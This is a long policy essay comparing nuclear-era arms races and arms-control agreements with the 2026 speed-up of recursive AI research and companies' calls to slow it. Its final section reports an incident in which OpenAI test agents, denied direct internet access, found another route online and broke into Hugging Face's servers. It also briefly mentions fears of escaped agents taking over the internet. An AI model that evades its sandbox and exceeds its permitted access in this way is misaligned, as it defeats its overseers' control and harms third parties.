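Six of the eight members at the meeting, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon whatever the Soviet Union did. They thought that if the Soviet Union ever used one, the American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective in reply. Their figures give this some support. A hydrogen bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb but would devastate only 20 to 100 times the area, because the area grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the energy:

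100^(2/3) ≈ 22 and 1,000^(2/3) = 100

About 22 atomic bombs aimed at different places could therefore destroy as large an area as one hydrogen bomb with the energy of 100.

The other two members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, also condemned the weapon but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test from a distance. The committee had found that only a full test would show whether a design worked, so a country could not be confident it had a usable weapon without testing it.

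In a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy, a former White House national security adviser, found no sign that anyone had put this idea to Truman. The president was left to choose between building the bomb and renouncing it alone. Acheson, by then secretary of state, saw no reason to think the Soviet Union would follow an American example. The military chiefs called it "intolerable" for only the Soviet Union to have the weapon. At a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950, Truman asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead. Soviet leaders made the same decision at about the same time, and Bundy found no evidence that they hesitated.

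Secrecy made it harder for officials to consider other choices. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. Truman wanted to decide before a public debate could begin. Fermi and Rabi did not campaign for their proposal.

For the next year the weapon looked less promising. In November 1950 the commission's chairman told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 to 150 atomic bombs, because it needed so much tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen. Then, in early 1951, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that avoided most of the technical obstacles. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes how the design brought scientists together behind the project. Hans Bethe, who had opposed the bomb, joined the work, and Oppenheimer later called the design "technically sweet". Before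 1951, neither government could be sure the weapon was possible, so both might have found it easier to give up then.

One more attempt came in 1952, from a panel that Acheson had appointed to study disarmament. At a meeting on 6 May, Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, suggested that the United States agree not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union gave the same assurance (State Department, *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament*, 1952). This would show whether Soviet leaders kept their word without inspections on Soviet territory.

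The panel, chaired by Oppenheimer, then urged the government to postpone the first full test, due that autumn, and seek a mutual ban. Its members argued that a successful test would prove to Soviet scientists that the weapon was possible, and that the United States had enough atomic bombs to risk a delay. Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan, replied that the Soviet Union would use a ban to catch up and then break it. He also doubted that the United States could always detect tests from outside the Soviet Union. Acheson and the defence secretary dismissed the proposal in October, and Truman never saw it. The test went ahead on 1 November with a yield of 10.4 megatons, roughly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

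The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953. In March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry, and the Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb 20 months later.

Strauss believed that Truman had acted just in time. The physicist Herbert York later compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still kept up. Bundy accepts York's technical case, but doubts that any president could have survived the political damage if the United States had held back and the Soviets had then seemed to make a breakthrough. He thinks the two governments may have missed a great opportunity, though he does not claim that Stalin would have accepted a test ban. Bundy had been the 1952 panel's executive secretary, so he was not a neutral observer. Andrei Sakharov,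 who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

Sakharov's objection applies most strongly to the unilateral renunciation that Oppenheimer favoured in 1949. A mutual test ban would have exposed a Soviet violation, and York's comparison suggests that the United States would then have had time to respond. Washington could have proposed such a ban at little risk, even if Moscow was likely to refuse.

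### Missiles with several warheads

In August 1968 the United States began flight-testing missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. One purpose was to get past Soviet missile defences. The Soviet Union did not flight-test MIRVs until 1973, so the United States was about five years ahead when the two countries began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969.

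MIRVs made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use up its whole force and destroy only 500 silos. With ten warheads per missile, it could destroy all 1,000 with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve.

In 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads, on terms that favored itself. The American version would have banned testing and deployment but required on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union had long refused. Satellites could count silos but could not see how many warheads were inside a missile. The Soviet version would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing. The United States had already done much of its testing, so a test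 ban would have preserved its advantage, while the Soviet proposal would have let the Soviet Union catch up.

In June 1970, the United States began deploying missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target (MIRVs), although the Senate had voted 72 to 6 for a mutual halt to new strategic weapons. The SALT accord of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed the same day, removed much of the original reason for MIRVs by limiting the missile defenses they were meant to overwhelm, but the deployment continued.

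During the 1970s the number of American strategic warheads about doubled, and the Soviet number more than tripled. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, so American officials soon worried that their silos were vulnerable. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the SALT negotiations from the White House, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, had wanted a ban on MIRVs and believed Washington never seriously tried to get one. Others doubt that the Soviet Union would have given up a technology it had not yet tested.

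SALT limited the number of missile launchers, but engineers put more warheads on each one. Better algorithms would weaken a cap on training compute in a similar way, except that a developer can copy an algorithm to every data centre at once, whereas engineers had to build and install each extra warhead.

### How far the cases share a pattern

The usual explanations for failures like these are a temporary lead, weak inspection and fear of the rival's programme. They fit some of the four cases better than others.

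| Case | Who was ahead | What the rival could observe | Who refused limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnoughts | Britain, narrowly at first | Ships under construction | Germany, without a promise of neutrality |
| Atomic bomb | United States | Little inside the Soviet Union | Each side rejected the other's plan |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States by 1952, narrowly | Large tests | American officials, before making an offer |
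| MIRVs | United States | Flight tests and silos, but not deployed warheads | Each side rejected the other's terms |

A temporary lead made agreement harder in most of these cases, but it was not always the leader who refused. Britain wanted limits that would have preserved its lead, and Germany rejected them for that reason. In 1946 and 1970 both sides proposed limits, but each wanted terms that reduced the other's advantage.

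Poor inspection explains less of these failures. British and German officials could count each other's battleships, although suspicion of secret building still caused the naval scare of 1909. Large hydrogen bomb tests were detectable, and the Fermi–Rabi proposal relied on this. Better inspection would have helped most with the Baruch Plan in 1946 and the proposed MIRV ban in 1970, but neither failed over inspection alone.

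In every case, governments feared the rival's programme. They sometimes overestimated it, as Britain did in 1909, but the fear was often justified. For example, Stalin was building a bomb while Gromyko proposed to ban it.

Trager argues more generally that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". He thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons were easier to reach because some major powers considered those weapons less effective than the alternatives. He therefore suggests letting a few countries keep a dangerous technology in return for stopping its spread. A deal like this on AI could unite the United States and China against other developers, but it would not slow the race between them.

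These cases show that alarm about a new weapon is not enough to produce an agreement. The advisers of 1949 deeply feared the hydrogen bomb, but the officials who made the decision were more afraid that only the Soviet Union would have it. Because all of these cases are races, they cannot show how often a shock leads to one.

### Danger from development itself

The main danger in all four cases came from the use of weapons in war, whereas Shulman and Armstrong warned that merely developing advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Truman lacked that reason for restraint, because the only country with a hydrogen bomb could expect to be safer, at least for a time.

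In 1942 physicists worried that a hydrogen bomb might ignite the light elements in the earth's crust, as Teller's rough calculations suggested. Galison and Bernstein recount that more realistic calculations that summer indicated it would not. The physicists could settle the question by calculation because they understood the relevant reactions well enough. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for an AI system that designs its successors, so a government may have to choose between stopping development and accepting a risk it cannot measure.

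In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that exploded with almost twice the predicted force. Its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. Protests spread around the world, and President Eisenhower considered proposing a moratorium on testing. But by June the defence secretary, the military chiefs and Strauss had opposed a halt, and Eisenhower reluctantly gave way. An AI accident could likewise make a president want limits without changing the views of the officials who want to keep racing. It might have a stronger effect if it threatened Americans directly, since the harm in 1954 fell on foreigners and many American officials still thought the bomb made their country safer.

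The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, prefers to compare the AI race to a later period, the nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s. By then both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and neither could expect to win a nuclear war unharmed. The comparison fits AI best if Washington and Beijing already think that winning the race would be dangerous. Ferguson calls for a new détente based on AI arms control, but in June 2026 he saw little sign of an agreement between them.

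## Shocks that were followed by agreements, 1962 to 1987

The nuclear rivalry of the early 1960s, which Ferguson prefers as a comparison for AI, also produced the first arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. Five shocks between 1962 and 1985 preceded important agreements but did not always cause them. Only two, China's first nuclear test and the arrival of missile defences, were clear jumps in technological capability. The other three, a nuclear crisis, a war scare and the discovery of the ozone hole, were more like an AI accident than an AI breakthrough.

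### The Cuban missile crisis, the hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at one in three or higher. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* quotes him as calling it "insane" that two men could decide to end civilisation.

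Slow communication had added to the danger. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Steven Miller (2020) describes how the two leaders had to improvise ways of bargaining, while Kennedy's advisers puzzled over contradictory letters from Khrushchev. A proposal for a direct link between the two capitals had failed in 1958. The United States proposed one again on 12 December 1962, less than seven weeks after the crisis ended, and the two governments signed an agreement the following June. The American paper, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, would generally have reserved the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy.

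The hotline agreement did not restrict anyone's weapons. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to reassure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who warned him of a clash over the same line. Steven Miller calls it an insurance policy that may or may not help in a given crisis. The evidence that the Cuban crisis caused the hotline agreement is strong, because the same idea had failed four years earlier and succeeded within months of the crisis.

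The history of the test ban goes back to the 1950s. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fear of radioactive fallout spread after an American test in 1954 sickened a Japanese fishing crew. In 1958 scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The three countries then stopped testing for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

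Underground tests were the main obstacle to an agreement, because a small one can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but Soviet leaders expected the inspectors to spy. Khrushchev later admitted in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to ban only atmospheric tests, which could be detected without inspectors, but Khrushchev refused. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) counts a record 178 tests by the four nuclear powers in 1962.

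The crisis made both leaders more willing to talk. On 28 October, the day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, he proposed further discussions on nuclear weapons, and Kennedy replied that a test ban should be a priority, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records. In December Khrushchev accepted inspections in principle but would allow only two or three a year. American officials had first wanted 20 and later 8 to 10. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but the two governments still could not agree on a number.

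They avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted the kind of limited ban he had rejected two years earlier, and on 5 August the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The crisis was only one cause of this treaty. In a letter that autumn, before the crisis, Kennedy had told Khrushchev that they were "within striking distance" of a ban on the same three kinds of test (Kennedy, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*). Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China. Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation in Moscow, believed Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate Beijing, and Kennedy hoped it would hinder China's bomb programme. Public fear of fallout helps explain why the governments settled for a ban on the dirtiest tests.

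Kennedy won the military chiefs' support for the treaty by promising vigorous underground testing. Both superpowers therefore continued to develop new weapons. Kimball and Boese think the treaty weakened public pressure for a complete ban by removing the most visible part of the arms race. An AI agreement that prohibited only visible harms, such as attacks by escaped systems, might likewise reduce public alarm while automated research continued inside companies.

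### China's bomb and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China tested its first nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964. Until then, American officials had disagreed about whether the spread of nuclear weapons was always bad. In 1961 the State Department's head of policy planning suggested helping India build a bomb before China had one. In June 1963 intelligence analysts expected India, Japan and West Germany to stay non-nuclear even if China built a bomb. The United States was also promoting a multilateral force, a plan to share control of some nuclear weapons within NATO. The Soviet Union feared that this would bring West Germany closer to a bomb, and would not sign a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons while the plan survived.

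After the test, Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to reconsider the policy. Its members disagreed at first but ended up unanimous. The *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Office of the Historian, warns that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". The committee thought an Indian or Japanese bomb would probably lead Pakistan, Israel and Egypt to follow, and then perhaps Germany. It also thought the Soviet Union probably shared the American interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

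By August 1965 the multilateral force was fading as an issue, and the two superpowers began to put forward draft treaties. More than 50 countries joined them and Britain in signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968. The treaty let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them. The other signatories promised not to acquire any and to accept international inspections of their civilian nuclear programmes. In return, they would get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

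Declassified documents give fairly strong evidence that China's test mattered. *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (Miller 2015), a draft paper based on these documents, argues that fear of a chain reaction persuaded Washington to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons even among its friends. The paper also describes two rival explanations. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers wanted to keep their allies dependent on them, after France and China had used their bombs to become more independent. Swango thinks the main targets were West Germany and India. China's test cannot be the whole explanation, because Ireland had already proposed a treaty at the United Nations in 1959.

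The three explanations agree that the superpowers were mainly limiting other countries. Gavin makes the same point in *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), and doubts that either superpower took its disarmament promises very seriously.

Fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than many people expected. American intelligence warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build them, but only five more have done so since, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while North Korea signed it and later built a bomb. Scholars disagree about how much of the restraint is due to the treaty. Domestic politics and American security guarantees also gave governments reasons not to build weapons.

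### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union began to install missile defences around Moscow. American military chiefs and members of Congress wanted a system of their own. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, feared that building one would make both countries less safe. Each relied on its ability to retaliate, so if one built defences, the other would add missiles to get past them. If a defender needs two interceptors to stop each warhead, an attacker who adds one missile with ten warheads forces the defender to add 20 interceptors.

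McNamara made this case to Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, but did not convince him. The Soviet Union rejected limits on defences alone and proposed to negotiate on defensive and offensive weapons together, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) treaty entered into force*. That September, McNamara reluctantly announced a light American missile defence system, presenting it as protection against China.

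Both governments had stronger reasons to compromise by the time they signed the treaty in 1972. The Soviet Union had nearly caught up in long-range missiles, so equal limits would no longer keep it behind, but it risked losing a race in radar and computing. In the United States, residents protested against plans to put nuclear-armed interceptors near their suburbs. In 1969 the Senate split evenly on whether to stop the interceptor programme, and the vice president broke the tie in its favour. The Carnegie Endowment describes research by the historian James Cameron on how Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon struggled to reconcile their own views of the arms race with such political pressure.

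The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one. Neither side needed inspectors on the other's territory, because satellites could see the large radars and launchers. Chyba (2020) points out in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* that even a barely credible missile defence requires tests that a rival can observe, whereas a government's advances in AI may stay hidden until or even after it uses them.

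The arrival of missile defence clearly caused the negotiations, since there would otherwise have been nothing to limit. But it does not explain their success in 1972 after failure in 1967, which owed more to rough parity and American domestic opposition. According to the National Security Archive, the treaty prevented a race in defences and may have slightly slowed the race in offensive weapons. Kissinger told Congress that it "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems", but both countries kept adding warheads to their missiles. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

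### The war scare of 1983 and the INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to respond by deploying new American missiles in Europe from 1983, unless negotiations made them unnecessary. President Reagan offered in 1981 to cancel them if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, but Soviet leaders refused.

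Several alarming events followed in 1983. In March Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme meant to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". According to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, some American conservatives imagined a shield that would stop every missile, while liberals saw a dangerous attempt to gain an advantage. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Later that month a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, which the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged to be a false alarm. In November NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet officers feared that it was cover for a real attack. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took that fear.

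The Soviet Union walked out of the missile talks in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived in Europe. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States, and in January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech. The political scientist Beth Fischer credits the 1983 war scare with much of this change, though some of Reagan's advisers said they had already been planning a softer approach.

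The talks advanced only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but failed to agree because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory and Reagan refused. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped requiring limits on SDI for a deal on intermediate-range missiles. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December.

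The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors watched the destruction and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country. They also had to tell the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Researchers have no comparable instrument for proving to rival experts whether an AI system will behave dangerously.

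The argument that American pressure led to the agreement is that the final terms closely resembled Reagan's 1981 offer, and Soviet leaders accepted them only after the new missiles were in Europe. Some of those missiles could reach Soviet territory within minutes, so Soviet leaders had a reason to want them removed. Many of Reagan's supporters also credit SDI. *The Star Wars Enigma* (Mosher, 2007) describes a long debate over whether SDI caused the Soviet Union's collapse.

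The argument for crediting Gorbachev's politics is that his predecessors responded to the same pressure by leaving the talks. Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and reform the economy, and he was willing to accept inspections and give up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans. The weapons researcher Pavel Podvig studied Soviet documents and concluded that SDI was not decisive in advancing arms control. At Reykjavik, SDI prevented a much larger agreement.

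Pressure probably explains more of the INF Treaty's terms, and Gorbachev probably explains more of its timing. The war scare is the weakest cause, since four years and two changes of Soviet leader separate it from the treaty. Aschenbrenner's proposal to win a decisive lead in AI and then offer China a deal also relies on pressure. The INF Treaty suggests that the proposal's success could depend heavily on who governed China and what they wanted.

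### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but many other countries did much less. A convention signed in Vienna in March 1985 committed its members to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

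Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station fell each spring to levels more than a third below those of earlier decades. Existing models had not predicted anything so sudden. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Poorer countries had ten more years to comply. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely and to create a fund to help poorer members pay for it. China and India joined soon afterwards.

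The hole's role is disputed, although the timing makes it look decisive. At the signing, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole, and an expedition reported the strongest evidence only afterward. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the delegates had deliberately based their talks on the older theory of gradual ozone loss. The political scientist Karen Litfin replies that the hole still made people more willing to act before the science was settled.

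Economic incentives also favoured limits. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. American officials estimated that following the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country took part. In the game models, this is the case in which each side does better by holding back, whatever the other does. The United States therefore did not need to trust its rivals before acting, though governments still needed a treaty to protect the ozone layer fully and to stop foreign producers from gaining an advantage.

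Compliance was fairly easy to check because a few companies made most of the CFCs and the gases can be measured in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. A hidden AI project can't be detected by sampling the air.

### The nine cases compared

The table compares these five cases with the four in which no agreement stopped the new weapon. Several entries are judgements that historians could dispute.

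| Case | Did the shock show a shared danger or a one-sided advantage? | Were the sides near parity? | Could they check compliance? | What did the deal limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnoughts | Advantage | Britain ahead, narrowly at first | Mostly, by watching shipyards | No deal |
| Atomic bomb | Mostly advantage | No | Not without inspectors | No deal |
| Hydrogen bomb | Advisers saw danger, officials saw advantage | United States narrowly ahead | Probably, for large tests | No deal |
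| Missiles with several warheads | Mostly advantage | Nearly in missiles, but not in this technology | Flight tests, but not deployed warheads | No limit on warheads |
| Cuban missile crisis | Shared danger | Not in warheads, but both were vulnerable | Yes, for the tests they banned | The edges: communication and atmospheric tests |
| China's test | Danger to both superpowers | Soviet Union catching up | Partly, with international inspectors | Mainly other countries |
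| Missile defence | Both | Nearly | Yes, by satellite | One important part of the arms race |
| War scare and SDI | Both | Nearly, overall | Yes, with inspectors | One class of missile, under 5% of warheads |
| Ozone hole | Shared danger | Not a military contest | Mostly | The main activity |

A sense of shared danger separates the two groups better than any other factor in the table. All five agreements involved it, though in the missile cases each side also feared the other's advantage.

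Parity is less reliable. In 1962 the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, although Fujimoto and Benz link the start of arms control to the disappearance of the American nuclear advantage. But neither country could expect to escape terrible damage in a war. Equal numbers mattered more in 1972, when the two countries were negotiating over the size of their forces.

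Compliance with most of the agreements could be checked reasonably well, partly because negotiators left out what they could not check. They excluded underground tests in 1963 and warheads in 1972. Only the Montreal Protocol limited the main activity that caused the danger. The nuclear agreements left the superpowers free to keep improving their most important weapons.

### Limits of the comparison

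Nine cases are far too few to estimate how often a shock leads to an agreement, especially because they were selected by outcome. All five agreements here followed some sign of shared danger. The table would look the same if another 45 such shocks had produced no agreement, though the success rate would then be only 10%.

The cases are also not independent. Seven of the nine involve the United States and the Soviet Union, and the talks that produced the ABM Treaty also failed to limit warheads. Each agreement had several causes and might have happened even if one had been absent. A single shock can also encourage both an arms buildup and an agreement. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 frightened Americans into building more missiles, but it also led Eisenhower to strengthen his science advisory committee, which then helped make the case for a test ban.

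The most serious problem is that the type of shock is not obvious at the time. In 1949 Fermi and Rabi saw the hydrogen bomb as a shared danger, while Truman's military chiefs saw it as an advantage. Hindsight may make past shocks too easy to classify, and a forecaster who has to classify an AI breakthrough on the day it happens will not have hindsight.

### Which features recursive AI research shares with each group

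As in the failed cases, the possible advantage from recursive AI research is large, and it is uncertain who will have it. The research is harder to observe than a battleship or a missile test, and better algorithms could undermine a limit on hardware. Chyba adds that states tend to assume the worst about progress they cannot see, and that a technology can change faster than governments can write rules for it.

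Recursive AI research resembles the cases that ended in agreement because an accident could harm both countries. A near miss with an AI system might lead to a crisis channel, as the Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Fearon thinks countries could cooperate against the spread of dangerous AI, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for this. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that tens of firms and countries develop AI, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is harder to keep from others than nuclear technology.

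A verified slowdown of AI research would be more ambitious than any of the nuclear agreements, because it would limit the main competition between the countries involved. The Montreal Protocol also limited the main competition, but CFC producers could sell a substitute, and no country expected to dominate the others by making more CFCs. AI developers have no obvious substitute for more capable AI. A government would have the incentives the United States had in 1987 only if it believed its own AI project would probably do it more harm than good, even if its rival kept going.

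## What governments and companies did in 2026 as AI research sped up

The events of 2026 are an early test of whether faster AI research makes an international agreement more likely. The test is limited because no company had fully automated its research and most of the important events took place within six months.

### What each position predicts

If faster AI research leads states to cooperate, leaders will probably talk more about shared danger as AI takes over the research, and then move towards limits. The leading country will probably be willing to give up some of its lead. If faster research leads states to race, leaders who take AI seriously will probably guard their chips and research more closely, and accept only agreements that don't restrict their own progress. If the pace of research isn't the deciding factor, agreements will probably follow accidents, trade talks and elections,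 and look much as they would have if AI research had kept its 2024 pace.

A crisis channel is compatible with all three positions because setting one up requires giving up so little. Cases in which a government or company gave something up, or refused to, are more informative. Their stated reasons are also evidence, but weaker, because a company about to sell shares and a president in the middle of trade talks both choose their words carefully.

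### Companies ask for a slower pace

In June, about a month before the year's most influential hacking incident, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. It based this appeal on the automation of its own research. It expected to slow down if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. It saw much less value in stopping alone, which would change who was in front without starting the wider deliberation it wanted.

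In mid-July AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI disclosed soon afterwards that they were its own. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing how well two models, one of them unreleased, could find and exploit security flaws. Its researchers had relaxed the models' safety limits for the test but had not given them direct internet access. The agents found another way online, guessed that Hugging Face might hold material from the test, and broke into its servers to look for it.

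Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

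Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not propose to halt training. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States could gain this time without losing its lead. In this respect, his plan is closer to Aschenbrenner's idea of using part of a lead to work on safety than to a treaty between equals.

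Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's essay. However, Sam Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale.

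### The November training delay

At the end of November, Amodei went further and announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

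Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports how the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled these measures. In the model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of the delay's length, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. If the 14-day wait stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

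In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a speed limit in American law that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. He suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve future ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that the waiting period would delay full automation by about two months and a later milestone by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions, and the calculation generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

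If the rule bound only American companies, and Chinese developers neither slowed down nor fell behind for other reasons, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up about 30% to 80% of a 6-to-12-month lead. A country could therefore adopt the rule alone once, but could not keep extending the delay without losing its lead.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about whether to pause AI research. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He supports safety talks with China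 but wants to keep the export controls on chips.

### Whether the companies meant it

Other critics doubt that Anthropic should set the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A common limit could protect its position, as Churchill's naval holiday would have protected Britain's. Karpf also asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

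On 18 November the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised a statement by the writer Steven Pinker, Nobel laureates and others. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accuses Anthropic's executives of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while telling prospective investors that it is a competitive advantage. According to the institute, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it may soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. The institute also says that earlier in the year Anthropic dropped promises to pause unsafe development. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wants Anthropic to immediately stop pursuing self-improvement and to push for a law that would bind its competitors too.

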